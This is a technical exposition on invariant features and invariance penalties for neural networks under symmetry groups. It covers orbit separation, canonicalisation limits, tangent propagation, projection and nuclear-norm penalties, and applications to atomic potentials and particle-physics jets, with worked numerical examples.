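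K is the number of independent directions at a point, which can be smaller than the number of generating fields. Rotation of the plane has one field and leaves 2 − 1 = 1 invariant of a single point, its radius. Rotations of space have three fields, but at any point other than the origin all three lie in the plane perpendicular to the line from the origin, so K = 2 and the distance from the origin is the only independent feature. Two points in space have six coordinates, and K = 3 unless they lie on one line through the origin. This leaves three independent features, for example the two lengths and the dot product. In general, m points that rotate together have 2m − 1 independent invariants in the plane and, for m of at least 2, 3m − 3 in space.

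### Where the local count misleads

The field x ∂x − y ∂y moves (x, y) to (eᵗx, e⁻ᵗy), so the product xy is invariant. Away from the origin n − K = 1, so near any such point xy is the only feature needed. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have xy = 1, and they lie on different orbits because the flow never changes the sign of a coordinate. A network whose only input is xy must give them the same output. The continuous invariant |x|y distinguishes them, since it equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The pair (xy, |x|y) takes different values on any two distinct orbits off the axes.

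The null-space method with a polynomial library would never find |x|y, because the field multiplies the monomial xᵃyᵇ by a − b, so the only polynomial invariants are the polynomials in xy. Even |x|y does not separate the orbits on the axes. The axes consist of five orbits, the origin and four half-axes. Each half-axis comes arbitrarily close to the origin, so every continuous invariant has the same value on all five orbits.

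The stretching field x ∂x + y ∂y is an extreme case of this. As the previous section showed, its only continuous invariants on the whole plane are constants, although the local count is again 1. Adriazola and colleagues also tested a three-dimensional version in which the third coordinate, z, stays fixed. On boxes that missed the line x = y = 0, their networks learned the two invariants that the local theorem predicts. On boxes that met the line, one of the two failed near it, while the other, z, remained valid.

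With the origin removed from the plane, nonconstant continuous invariants exist again, but one feature is no longer enough to capture them all. Each orbit is now a ray, determined by its direction, so the orbit space is a circle. The two functions x/r and y/r, where r is the distance from the origin, together separate the rays. A single continuous invariant cannot separate them, because a continuous function on a circle takes every value between its minimum and its maximum at least twice.

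Continuous invariants can also fail to separate orbits that do not converge to a common point. Let two points in the plane rotate about the origin, the first at rate 1 and the second at rate √2. Their radii stay fixed while their angles θ₁ and θ₂ trace a path on a torus. Each full turn of θ₁ advances θ₂ by √2 turns, and because √2 is irrational, the values of θ₂ after successive turns never repeat. Infinitely many distinct values on a circle include pairs that are arbitrarily close, so some whole number of turns of θ₁ shifts θ₂ by a tiny step, and repeating that step brings θ₂ close to every angle. The orbit thus passes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus, and a continuous invariant must be constant there. Four coordinates and one field give three local invariants, but every continuous invariant is a function of the two radii. The third local invariant, θ₂ − √2θ₁, is defined on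 any small patch of the torus but not on the whole torus, because a full turn of θ₁ changes it by √2 turns.

With rates 2 and 3 instead, the third invariant remains. The combination 3θ₁ − 2θ₂ changes only by whole turns when either angle makes a full turn, so its sine and cosine are well defined. Features of this kind therefore work at rates for which canonicalisation with the elliptic layer of the previous section failed under every ordering of the blocks.

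The groups in the failed examples are not compact. A group of matrices is compact if it is closed and bounded. Rotations of space form a compact group, but stretchings do not, because their matrix entries can grow without limit. The irrational double rotation group is bounded but not closed, because its transformations come arbitrarily close to some outside the group, such as rotating the second point alone.

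When a compact group acts linearly, polynomial invariants separate any two distinct orbits. The orbits are closed, bounded and disjoint, so some continuous function is 0 on one and 1 on the other. Some polynomial approximates this function on both orbits with error below 1/3. Averaging that polynomial over the group gives an invariant function, which is still a polynomial because a linear change of variables does not raise the degree. The average is below 1/3 on the first orbit and above 2/3 on the second.

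### Generating, independent and separating features

It is easy to confuse three properties that a set of invariant features may have. The features generate the polynomial invariants if every polynomial invariant is a polynomial in them. They are functionally independent if none is a function of the others, and they separate orbits if no two orbits give the same values. Two planar points p and q that rotate together show how these come apart. Write

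a = ‖p‖², b = ‖q‖², c = p · q, and s for the signed area x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

The invariants a, b, c and s satisfy c² + s² = ab. For p = (3, 4) and q = (1, 2), a = 25, b = 5, c = 11 and s = 2, so c² + s² = 121 + 4 = 125 = ab.

| Features | Generate all polynomial invariants | Functionally independent | Separate orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, s | yes | no | yes |
| a, b, c | no | yes | no |
| a − b, c, s | no | yes | yes |

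The first set is dependent because c² + s² = ab. The second set has the right number of independent features, 4 − 1 = 3, but takes the same values on a pair and its mirror image. With p = (1, 0), for example, q = (0, 1) and q = (0, −1) both give a = b = 1 and c = 0.

The third set separates because

(a + b)² = (a − b)² + 4(c² + s²),

so a − b, c and s determine a + b, and hence a and b. In the example, 20² + 4 × 125 = 900, which gives a + b = 30 and a = 25. But a is not a polynomial in the three features, because recovering it takes a square root. A network with these inputs would have to learn that square root, which has a kink where both points are at the origin.

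According to García-Castellanos, Bellaard and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields*, separation gives a model its full expressiveness, and functional independence keeps its input small. Generating sets can be far larger than separating ones. Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *If you can distinguish, you can express*, give an example with a finite group, the n-th roots of unity, which acts on a pair of complex numbers (x, y) by multiplying both by the same root. Generating all the polynomial invariants takes n + 1 monomials of degree n, but three of them, xⁿ, xⁿ⁻¹y and yⁿ, already separate the orbits. The values of xⁿ and yⁿ determine x and y up to an n-th root of unity each, and xⁿ⁻¹y determines how the two roots are related.

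### Why separating features are enough

Let h = (h₁, …, h_N) be continuous invariant features that separate orbits, let Ω be a closed, bounded set of inputs, and let f be any continuous invariant function. If two inputs have the same features, they lie on the same orbit, so f has the same value at both. There is therefore a function F, defined on h(Ω), such that f(x) = F(h(x)) for every x in Ω.

F is also continuous. Suppose the feature values h(x₁), h(x₂), … approach h(x), with all the inputs in Ω. Because Ω is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the inputs converges to a point x′ in Ω, and h(x′) = h(x) because h is continuous. So x′ and x share an orbit, and along the subsequence F(h(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ) approaches f(x′) = f(x) = F(h(x)). Every subsequence contains a further one that behaves this way, so the whole sequence F(h(xᵢ)) approaches F(h(x)).

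By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and any continuous, non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough. Applying such a network to h gives an invariant function within any chosen ε of f on Ω.

Dym and Gortler proved the step from f to F, and García-Castellanos and colleagues use it to justify their own features. The step does not require a compact group, but compactness guarantees that continuous separating features exist. The saddle and stretching fields have none on the whole plane.

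Yarotsky (2018), in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*, reached the same conclusion for compact groups, starting from generating features. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial is within ε of f. Averaging it over the group gives an invariant polynomial, which is still within ε because f is invariant. By a theorem of Hilbert, a finite set of invariant polynomials generates all the others, so the averaged polynomial is a polynomial in those features. A network can approximate that polynomial to within another ε, so the total error is at most 2ε.

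The generating set in this proof can be very large. For 100 points rotating together in space, it contains 5,050 dot products (counting squared lengths) and 161,700 determinants of triples of points. Yarotsky uses a theorem of Weyl to reduce these numbers while keeping the network complete. Each hidden unit first forms three weighted sums of the points, with trainable weights, and then uses only the six dot products and one determinant of those three vectors.

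Blum-Smith and colleagues use a more general form of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. If a set of continuous functions separates the points of a compact space, then sums and products of those functions approximate every continuous function on it. Applied to the orbit space, the theorem again shows that separation is enough. It does not show how large a network must be, and they note that the approximation rates for different separating sets are generally unknown.

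Features that separate orbits are also not enough to capture every invariant function if the network that uses them is restricted. Blum-Smith and colleagues describe three architectures with one hidden layer whose output does not depend on the order of n input numbers. All three can separate any two orbits. When n is at least 3, each can approximate strictly more functions than the one before, and only the last can approximate every continuous invariant function. The difference comes from how the group permutes the hidden units and which weights the architecture allows.

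The proofs so far also assume a fixed number of inputs, while many models accept point clouds of any size. In *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality*, Yao, Levin and Díaz (2026) place inputs of every size in one infinite-dimensional space and apply the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to its orbits. Working with orbits helps because more sets become compact. For lists of numbers in which order doesn't matter, the limiting objects are functions on the unit interval, and their orbits are probability distributions. The set of functions with values between 0 and 1 is not compact, but the set of distributions on that range is.

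In infinite dimensions, though, continuity depends on how one measures distance between inputs. For example, the mean of the squares of a list is continuous in the Wasserstein-2 distance between distributions but not in the Wasserstein-1 distance. Yao and colleagues show that several widely used architectures are discontinuous in the distance natural to their task or are not universal, and propose modifications that make them both continuous and universal.

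### How many separating features

The orbit space has dimension D, which is n − K at a typical point. Fewer than D continuous features cannot separate orbits, because no continuous map from a D-dimensional region into fewer dimensions is one-to-one. Blum-Smith and colleagues state that 2D + 1 features always suffice for a compact group.

The bound comes from counting dimensions. Pairs of different orbits form a set of dimension 2D. A feature drawn at random from a rich enough family fails to separate only a subset with one dimension fewer, and each further feature removes another dimension, so 2D + 1 features separate every pair. With D + 1 features, the unseparated pairs form a set of dimension D − 1. These pairs involve only a thin set of orbits, so D + 1 features separate all inputs outside a set of zero volume.

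Blum-Smith and colleagues describe how Dym and Gortler turned this count into a recipe for drawing the features. Each pair of orbits must agree on only a thin set of the family's parameters. A family that meets this condition for m points in space, up to rotation and reflection, is the squared length of a random weighted sum,

‖w₁p₁ + … + w_m p_m‖².

If two clouds are not rotated or reflected copies of each other, some dot product pᵢ · pⱼ differs between them. The difference between their features is then a nonzero quadratic polynomial in the weights, which is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. For 100 points, D is 297, so 2D + 1 = 595 such features separate all orbits, compared with the 5,050 dot products. The symmetry includes reflections, so a cloud and its mirror image have the same features.

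Sometimes D features are enough. The pair of planar points above has D = 3, and the three features a − b, c and s separate its orbits, although the general bound is 7. García-Castellanos and colleagues treat two points in the plane together with a third that a model stores as a latent position, under all rotations, reflections and translations. Subtracting the symmetry's three independent directions from the six coordinates gives D = 3, and the three squared distances between the points separate the orbits. The plane without its origin, under stretching, has D = 1, but its orbits are rays that together form a circle, and separating them takes two features, which is more than D but below the general bound.

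### When orbit representatives must jump

Canonicalisation separates orbits because each orbit has its own representative. But the previous section's rule for two planar points, which rotates the first onto the horizontal axis, jumps when the first point passes through the origin, and any other rule would also jump somewhere.

Suppose a continuous rule existed for all pairs, and let α be the angle through which it turns a given pair. Unless both points are at the origin, α is unique up to whole turns and varies continuously with the pair. Rotating the pair by t reduces α by t, because the representative stays the same. So as the pair makes one full turn, α makes one full turn backwards.

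The pairs fill a four-dimensional space with one point missing, so we can shrink this loop of inputs continuously to a single pair without touching the missing point. The number of turns that α makes round the loop is a whole number, so it cannot change as the loop shrinks. But α makes no turns when the loop is a single pair, which contradicts the one backward turn at the start.

The argument fails for a single nonzero point in the plane, because a loop around the origin cannot shrink to a point without crossing the origin. Rotating every point to (r, 0), where r is its distance from the origin, is a continuous rule in this case. A continuous rule also exists for pairs whose first point stays away from the origin. A discontinuity becomes unavoidable when the input space contains enough configurations for an orbit to shrink to a point while avoiding the excluded ones.

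*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves impossibility results of this kind for common groups of rotations and permutations. Canonicalised networks can still be complete, because any invariant function f takes the same value on an input and on its representative, so a network that approximates f on the representatives approximates it everywhere. However, the same architecture can also represent discontinuous functions, and nothing in it prevents training from choosing one.

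Their remedy is to average over several representatives with continuous weights. For two points p and q, the method aligns one copy of the input by p and another by q, then weights their outputs by ‖p‖²/(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) and ‖q‖²/(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), respectively. As p approaches the origin, the first copy still jumps, but its weight goes to zero. Continuous separating features such as a − b, c and s avoid the problem because they do not pick a representative from the orbit.

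### Complete networks for point clouds and images

A molecule is a point cloud with no natural order to its points, so a model should ignore reordering as well as rotation. Many models use message passing, in which each point repeatedly updates its features from those of the other points. If distances between points are the only geometric input, such a model is rotation-invariant but incomplete. The full table of distances determines a cloud up to rotation and reflection, but each point receives its distances as an unordered collection, and some different clouds produce the same collections.

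Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds* that a small addition makes such a model complete. The model first computes an invariant feature for each point from the lengths and dot products available there. For each point, it then forms two vectors as weighted sums of all the positions. The weights depend on the invariant features, so the vectors rotate with the cloud. The two vectors and their cross product usually form a basis of space. The model writes the coordinates of the whole cloud in each point's basis and sums the results over all points.

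If the two vectors are independent at even one point, the recorded coordinates determine the cloud up to rotation and reordering. In the hard case, the cloud is so symmetric that the two vectors are parallel at every point, whatever the weights. Dym and colleagues reduce this case to sets of points on a sphere that Leech completely classified in 1957: regular polygons on a great circle, the same polygons with two poles added, and sixteen sets built from the vertices, edge midpoints and face centres of the Platonic solids. They check the sixteen sets by computer in exact arithmetic.

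One copy of the network separates any given pair of different clouds for almost every choice of weights. To separate all pairs with one choice of weights, Dym and colleagues run 2δ + 1 independent copies, where δ is the dimension of the input space. This is the same count as before, but with the dimension of the input space instead of the dimension of the space of orbits. For 100 points in three dimensions that each carry one extra number, such as a charge, δ is 400 and the bound is 801 copies. A standard network applied to the copies' outputs can then approximate every continuous invariant function on a closed, bounded set.

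One copy of the network with random weights separated all 21 pairs of clouds that distance-based networks cannot tell apart, in each of 100 draws. But at a width of 4 units, the outputs for one pair differed by only 7.7 × 10⁻¹². After training at that width, the model classified the ten simplest pairs correctly in 75 of 100 runs, compared with 100 of 100 at width 32. A proof of separation guarantees only that the outputs differ, but training needs the difference to be large enough to use. Dym and colleagues did not test the network on molecular energies or other real prediction tasks.

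For images, *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses moments. The moment mₖ is a complex number that measures how strongly the brightness around a point varies k times per turn. Rotating the image by t multiplies mₖ by e^(ikt). Flusser's classical features cancel these factors by comparing every moment with m₁. They separate patterns up to rotation whenever m₁ is not zero, but m₁ is zero for some patterns, such as any with exact fourfold symmetry.

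Karella and colleagues replace the single reference with all pairs. Their features are the magnitudes |mₖ| and, for each pair k < j, the product

mₖ^(j/d) · mⱼ^(−k/d), where d is the greatest common divisor of k and j.

For k = 2 and j = 3 this is m₂³/m₃², whose phase is 3θ₁ − 2θ₂, the combination that was invariant on the torus. They prove that these features separate all patterns described by moments up to a given order, provided the total brightness m₀ is not negative, since the features keep only its magnitude. They also prove that this fails if any one feature is dropped. For example, when only mₖ and mⱼ are nonzero, only their joint feature depends on their relative orientation.

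A set of features can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest possible. With moments up to order 10, the input has 21 real coordinates and the orbit space has dimension 20, so 41 well-chosen features are enough. The set of Karella and colleagues has 101 real numbers, from 11 magnitudes and 45 complex products. Its features are also not functionally independent, because the magnitudes of the moments determine those of the products.

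The networks they train on real images use a set of features that takes less computation, consisting of the magnitudes and a term proportional to cos(θₖ − kθ₁) for each k, where θₖ is now the phase of mₖ. Karella and colleagues state that this set does not separate all patterns. The cosine determines each relative angle only up to sign, so flipping the sign of one angle but not the others gives a different pattern with the same features, and the two patterns are generally not mirror images.

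On a synthetic task with threefold and fourfold symmetric patterns, where m₁ is zero, the set that needs less computation performed at chance, about 50%, while a version that compares moments with other references reached about 99%. Such cases are rare in ordinary images, and switching to that version did not improve accuracy on them. The set that needs less computation also beat Flusser's, which separates every pattern with nonzero m₁, on all four benchmarks that Karella and colleagues compared. On satellite scenes, for example, it reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for Flusser's. They attribute the advantage to numerical stability, since Flusser's features raise moments to high powers and can become very large.

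## Penalising change along the vector field during training

Invariant features settle the question of invariance before training starts. An invariance penalty leaves the inputs and the architecture alone and puts the condition X(f) = 0 into the training loss instead. Let f be the network, x₁, …, x_N the training inputs and y₁, …, y_N their targets, and let ℓ measure the error of one prediction, for example by its square. Training then minimises

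(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + γ · (1/N) Σ (X(f)(xᵢ))².

The first term is the data loss. The second is the mean squared rate at which the output changes along the flow, multiplied by the penalty weight γ. If the symmetry has several generating fields, the loss includes one such mean for each. The penalty does not use targets, so it can also be computed on unlabelled inputs. The choice of inputs affects where the trained network is close to invariant.

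### Computing the derivative

X(f) is the derivative of f in a single direction, so we can compute it without the whole gradient by sending the input through the network together with its arrow, the vector that X assigns to it. A layer that turns the values v into Wv + b turns the arrow u into Wu, because b is constant. An activation function σ turns a value a with rate of change s into σ(a) with rate of change σ′(a)s. The rate of change at the output is X(f).

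For the one-unit network f = tanh(0.1x + 0.2y) under planar rotation, the vector field at (3, 4) is (−4, 3). The value before the activation is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and its rate of change along the field is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. The slope of tanh at 1.1 is about 0.359, so X(f) is about 0.072 and this input adds γX(f)² ≈ 0.0052γ to the penalty before averaging. Each generating field needs one pass to compute this rate of change, which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Backpropagation through both passes then gives the gradient with respect to the weights.

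If the network has one output, a backward pass is an alternative. It gives the full gradient of f with respect to the input, and each extra field then adds only a dot product between that gradient and the field's vector at the input, which takes almost no computation.

### Tangent propagation and its link to augmentation

Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed this penalty in *Tangent Prop* (1991) for recognising handwritten characters. To find the field's vector at an image, they rotated the image by a small angle, subtracted the original pixel by pixel and divided by the angle. They smoothed the images first because a raw grid of pixels does not change smoothly as the image turns.

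They saw two drawbacks in augmentation. The user has to choose the size and number of distortions, and training is slow because the distorted copies are so similar to the originals. They compared the two methods on a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Augmentation used nine training points spread over the flat stretches, and the penalty used three points with a target derivative of zero at each. Augmentation took 8,000 sweeps through its data to reach stable performance and the penalty took 1,300. Each sweep took nine forward passes with augmentation and six with the penalty, so the penalty was about ten times faster overall, though the problem suits it very well.

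Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (1994), worked out how closely the two methods agree. Suppose augmentation moves each input along the flow by a random amount a with mean zero and variance σ². To second order in a,

f(Ψ(a, x)) ≈ f + a X(f) + ½a² X(X(f)).

Substituting this into the squared error and averaging over a gives

(f − y)² + σ² (X(f))² + σ² (f − y) X(X(f)).

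The middle term is the invariance penalty with γ = σ². For g = x + y² at (3, 4) with a target of 12.5, g = 19, X(g) = 20 and X(X(g)) = −17. If a is 0.1 or −0.1 radians with equal probability, σ² is 0.01 and the three terms are 42.25, 4 and −1.105, which sum to about 45.15. Calculating the average directly, by rotating the point both ways and averaging the two squared errors, gives 45.09.

The last term couples the error on the data with the change along the flow. Leen shows that it is negligible at the optimum if the network is flexible enough to predict the average target at every input. Small distortions then shift the optimum only by order σ², so f − y is on average also of order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. The agreement concerns where the optimum lies, and Leen leaves open whether training takes the same path to it.

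It also fails for large σ, when the higher-order terms matter, so small distortions cannot imitate a large penalty weight. In the experiment with flat stretches, Simard and colleagues could make the penalty very strong, but distortions large enough to have the same effect would have pushed the points off the flat stretches.

### Finite transformations and the distance to the orbit average

Shaw and colleagues multiply the data loss by 1 − λ and the derivative penalty by λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and may change during training. For a fixed λ below 1, this has the same minimiser as leaving the data loss unweighted and multiplying the penalty by γ = λ/(1 − λ). They note that the method resembles physics-informed neural networks, which are trained with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. Here the equation is X(f) = 0, which usually describes a symmetry rather than the laws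 governing a physical system.

Their test uses the quartic function 2x⁴ − 2x²y² + y⁴ and its field. They drew 2,000 points from a thin strip, with x between −4 and 4 and y within 0.1 of zero, and fitted a general polynomial of degree 4 by gradient descent. Without the penalty, the fit was good on the strip but had a coefficient of 1.72 for y⁴ instead of 1, and a spurious term 2.25xy. With λ = 0.5, it was very nearly

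2.0000x⁴ − 2.0000x²y² + 0.9594y⁴.

The cosine similarity between the learned function and the true function is 1 when the two are equal up to scale. On the square with both coordinates between −3 and 3, it was 0.8847 without the penalty and 0.9998 with it.

On the strip, y⁴ is at most 0.0001, so the data barely constrain its coefficient. But the derivative of y⁴ along the field, 4y³(2x³ − xy²), reaches about 0.51 at the ends of the strip, so the penalty can detect a wrong coefficient that the data loss cannot. The example is also favourable, because the only invariant polynomials of degree up to 4 are a constant plus a multiple of the target, and every orbit in the test square crosses the strip.

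A second kind of penalty is the squared difference (f(Ψ(t, x)) − f(x))², where each input x is transformed by a randomly drawn finite amount t. It needs no derivative with respect to the input, only one more forward pass. For small t it is approximately t²(X(f))², so the two penalties then differ only by a scale factor.

A third kind penalises the distance between the network and its orbit average. To compare all three, look at g = x + y² on the circle of radius 5. In terms of the polar angle θ,

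g = 12.5 + 5 cos θ − 12.5 cos 2θ.

The constant is the orbit average, and the two waves are the departure from invariance. Their mean squares are 12.5 and 78.125. Each penalty adds up these mean squares with different weights:

| Penalty, averaged over the circle | Weight of a wave that repeats k times per turn | Value for g |
|---|---|---|
| Squared derivative (X(g))² | k² | 325 |
| Squared change under a uniformly random rotation | 2 | 181.25 |
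| Squared distance to the orbit average | 1 | 90.625 |

The derivative penalty penalises fast variation along the orbit heavily and slow drift lightly, while the other two penalise all frequencies equally.

Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, use the distance to the average and prove that it bounds the worst case over the group. Let d be the root mean square distance to the average, and let e be the largest root mean square change that any single transformation causes. Then d ≤ e ≤ 2d. The first inequality holds because the difference between the function and its average is itself an average of such changes. The second holds because the average does not change, so all the change comes from the remainder, which contributes at most d before the transformation and d after it. For g on the circle, d is 9.52 and e is 18.4, close to the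 upper limit of 19.04.

Averaging a whole network over a group takes a lot of computation, so Berndt and Stühmer apply the idea to each layer's weight matrix. In the planar case, equivariant matrices, which rotate their output together with their input, have rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The nearest such matrix to one with rows (3, 1) and (2, 1) has a = 2 and b = 0.5. The remainder has rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, −1), and the penalty is its squared length, 6.5. Computing it requires no data or sampled rotations. For general continuous rotations, they write the weights in terms of frequencies, then find the nearest equivariant matrix by deleting the entries that mix different frequencies and averaging within the remaining blocks. The total change of the network is at most a constant times the sum of the layers' remainders, but the constant depends on the size of the weights. Penalising each layer separately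 also discourages asymmetry in one layer that a later layer would have cancelled.

The projection penalty was tested on removing the streaks that metal implants cause in CT images, using 14,000 images and three existing networks, with quarter turns as the symmetry. A training epoch with the penalty took about 40% less time than one with randomly sampled rotations and used about half the memory. Image quality, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, was higher than with sampled rotations for all three networks. One of them, though, did better with no penalty, at 42.36 decibels against 41.88 with the projection penalty.

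Berndt and Stühmer also tested continuous rotations on three-dimensional medical images. In classifying organs, a network with exact rotation symmetry reached 60.7% accuracy, an ordinary convolutional network 92.0% and the penalised one 93.3%. They suggest that exact symmetry prevents the network from telling left from right. On synapse images, the exactly symmetric network reached 73.8%, the ordinary one 71.6% and the penalised one 77.4%. The penalty gave no benefit on lung nodules.

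### The nuclear-norm penalty

The penalties so far push towards symmetry under the whole group at once. Otto and colleagues designed theirs for cases where only part of a candidate group is a true symmetry and which part is unknown. They use a matrix with one column for each generating field, holding the values of that field's derivative of F at sample points. If a combination of fields annihilates F, the same combination of columns is zero, so the rank of the matrix is the number of independent symmetries that F breaks. Rank is hard to minimise because it jumps between whole numbers, so they replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex function of F.

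Two functions on the square with coordinates between −1 and 1 show how the nuclear norm differs from a sum of squared derivatives. The candidate fields are translations along x and along y. The function x² + y² breaks both symmetries. The function (x + y)²/√2 breaks only one independent direction of translation, because it does not change when a point moves in the direction (1, −1). The sum of the two mean squared derivatives is 8/3 for both functions, so a squared penalty does not distinguish them. The nuclear norm does, at 2.31 for the first function and 1.63 for the second. With only one candidate field, the nuclear norm is the root mean square of X(F) and loses this advantage.

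Otto and colleagues first tested how many samples it takes to recover a polynomial exactly. They generated random polynomials that depend on only a few features, either linear combinations of the coordinates or distances to chosen centres, and then picked the polynomial with the smallest nuclear norm that fit the samples. A quadratic in 30 variables has 496 coefficients, so recovering it without the nuclear norm penalty takes 496 samples. The penalty reduced this number, especially for polynomials with fewer features, which have more symmetry. The largest problem with rotations and translations as candidate symmetries, in 30 dimensions, took about 40 minutes to solve on one processor.

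The extrapolation experiment used five masses joined by springs and falling under gravity. The training data were 100 snapshots from two trajectories in which every mass stayed in the vertical x–z plane. Otto and colleagues fitted a linear model of the motion, with all rotations and translations of space as candidate symmetries. Gravity breaks rotational symmetry except about the vertical axis. For comparison, they fitted a model with a penalty that favours zero coefficients.

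No mass moved in the y direction in the training data, so the sparsest model that fits the data has no terms for that direction, and it failed on test trajectories in three dimensions. A rotation about the vertical axis turns the x direction, which the data cover, into the y direction. The symmetry penalty therefore recovered the correct model structure, and the resulting model followed the test trajectory.

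For neural networks, the nuclear norm is applied to the layers together. On a pendulum made of two masses and two springs, an ordinary network's predictions worsened abruptly when the training set shrank from 100 short stretches of trajectory to 50, while those of the penalised networks worsened gradually. The penalised networks took about five times as long to train.

### Penalising rotation in an atomic-energy model

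An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them, with far less computation than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Such models can build in rotation symmetry exactly, but some learn it from data (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*). *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and adds a derivative penalty called equigrad.

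They multiply the atomic positions, and the vectors that describe a crystal's repeating cell, by a rotation matrix R that equals the identity and so changes nothing. To differentiate with respect to it, they write R as the exponential of G − Gᵀ, where G is a 3 × 3 matrix of zeros. For an isolated molecule, the gradient of the energy E with respect to the entry of G in row x and column y is

Σ (x ∂E/∂y − y ∂E/∂x), summed over the atoms,

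which is X(E) for rotation in the x–y plane. The other entries give the other two planes. Since the force on an atom is minus the gradient of the energy, this sum is also minus the net torque that the model's forces exert on the molecule. A real molecule in empty space exerts no net torque on itself, and the penalty pushes the model's spurious torque towards zero.

This penalty needs no extra backward pass in the versions of Orb-v3 that compute forces by differentiating the energy, because the pass from the energy to the positions also gives the gradient that the penalty uses. Other versions of Orb-v3 predict forces directly, so the penalty would add a backward pass that they otherwise don't need.

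Rhodes and colleagues measured the effect by randomly rotating each of the 103 structures in a thermal-conductivity benchmark many times and computing the standard deviation of the predicted energy. Training with equigrad reduced this standard deviation about fivefold. They then ran the benchmark itself with two settings of Phonopy, a program that computes crystal vibrations. The scores below are errors, so lower is better.

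| Model | All displacements calculated | Displacements skipped by crystal symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Orb-v3, default loss | 0.222 | 0.868 |
| Orb-v3, equigrad | 0.232 | 0.365 |
| MACE-MPA | 0.412 | 0.412 |

The program moves atoms by small amounts, uses the model to calculate the resulting forces and estimates higher derivatives of the energy from the differences. In a symmetric crystal, many displacements are rotated or reflected copies of one another. The second setting calculates the forces for one of them and rotates or reflects those forces to fill in the rest. This is valid only if the model's energy is invariant. Otherwise, the filled-in forces are slightly wrong, and dividing by the small displacement magnifies the error. The error grows most for the model with the default loss, to almost four times its previous size. Equigrad limits the increase to a factor of about 1.6.

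In the first setting, which does not rely on the shortcut, equigrad scores marginally worse. MACE-MPA scores the same in both columns, as expected, because its architecture has rotation symmetry built in. Its error is higher than Orb-v3 with equigrad in both columns, but the two models were trained on different data, so the gap does not show that a penalty is better than exact symmetry.

### Lorentz symmetry in particle physics

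Particle physics has a larger symmetry group, the Lorentz group, which consists of the rotations and boosts (changes to a viewpoint moving at constant velocity) that leave the laws of physics unchanged. The energy and momentum of a particle form a four-vector (E, p_x, p_y, p_z), on which the group acts through three rotation fields and three boost fields. The boost along z, for example, has the field p_z ∂E + E ∂p_z, and the derivative of E² − p_z² along it is zero. Real detectors break the symmetry, since the beams have a fixed direction and particles of very low energy go unrecorded. *SEAL* (Hebbar, Madula and colleagues, 2025) therefore encourages Lorentz invariance with a penalty instead of imposing it.

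They compare two versions of the penalty. The infinitesimal penalty averages the squared derivatives along the six fields. The global penalty applies a random boost to each input, at up to about 97% of the speed of light, and penalises the squared change in the output. The speed is capped because boosts can be arbitrarily large and the group has no uniform distribution to draw from. The global penalty samples no rotations, but a network that is exactly invariant to all boosts is also invariant to rotations, because the bracket of two boost fields is a rotation field.

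In a regression on 100,000 random four-vectors with an exactly invariant target, Hebbar and colleagues tested the networks on increasingly boosted inputs. The infinitesimal penalty with a weight of 100 gave the lowest error up to about 40% of the speed of light, but the error with the global penalty grew more slowly with the boost. When they added a small symmetry-breaking term to the target, the global penalty with a weight of 0.1 did best up to about 80% of the speed of light. For small boosts, the two penalties gave similar results when the global weight was the infinitesimal weight divided by the square of the largest sampled speed (as a fraction of the speed of light), as the approximation t²(X(f))² predicts.

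In the realistic test, a transformer with 1.3 million parameters was trained on 16 million simulated jets, or sprays of particles, to pick out those that come from top quarks. Both penalties made the output change less under boosts, but neither improved performance on the original test jets. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.891 without a penalty and 0.890 with the infinitesimal one. PELICAN, a network that is exactly Lorentz-invariant, also scored 0.890.

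The penalties did make a difference when Hebbar and colleagues trained networks on jets with a transverse momentum (the part perpendicular to the beam) of up to 1 TeV and tested them on jets above that. All the networks did about equally well up to 1.5 TeV. Above that, the unpenalised network's accuracy fell quickly and varied widely between training runs. The globally penalised network had the highest accuracy and the smallest variation.

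Adding either penalty doubled the time for a training step on 256 jets, from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds. Neither penalty slowed the trained network, which evaluated 256 jets in 0.005 seconds. For the same number of jets, PELICAN took 0.4 seconds per training step and 0.2 seconds to evaluate.

### What can go wrong in training

As with learned invariants, a network can lower the penalty without becoming more invariant, by making its output smaller. The data loss opposes this, but the outcome depends on how flexible the network is. Suppose the data loss is the squared error and the targets on the circle of radius 5 follow the non-invariant function g = x + y². On this circle, g is the constant 12.5 plus two waves, which repeat once and twice per turn. A network that can fit each wave separately keeps the constant and shrinks a wave that repeats k times per turn by the factor 1/(1 + γk²). With γ =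 1, the first wave shrinks to a half and the second to a fifth. A rigid network that can only rescale g ends up at 0.43g, so it also shrinks the invariant part, from 12.5 to about 5.4.

A classifier can also reduce the penalty without becoming more invariant if the penalty is applied to the predicted probability, which hardly changes where the classifier is very confident. The final sigmoid turns scores into probabilities, and at a score of 5 the probability changes at only 0.0066 times the rate of the score. Applying the penalty to the score removes this effect but not the incentive to make scores small. Dividing the derivative along the field by the lengths of the gradient and the field, as Adriazola and colleagues do for learned invariants, removes both. However, the ratio is undefined wherever the gradient is zero, as it is for a constant function, even though a constant function is invariant.

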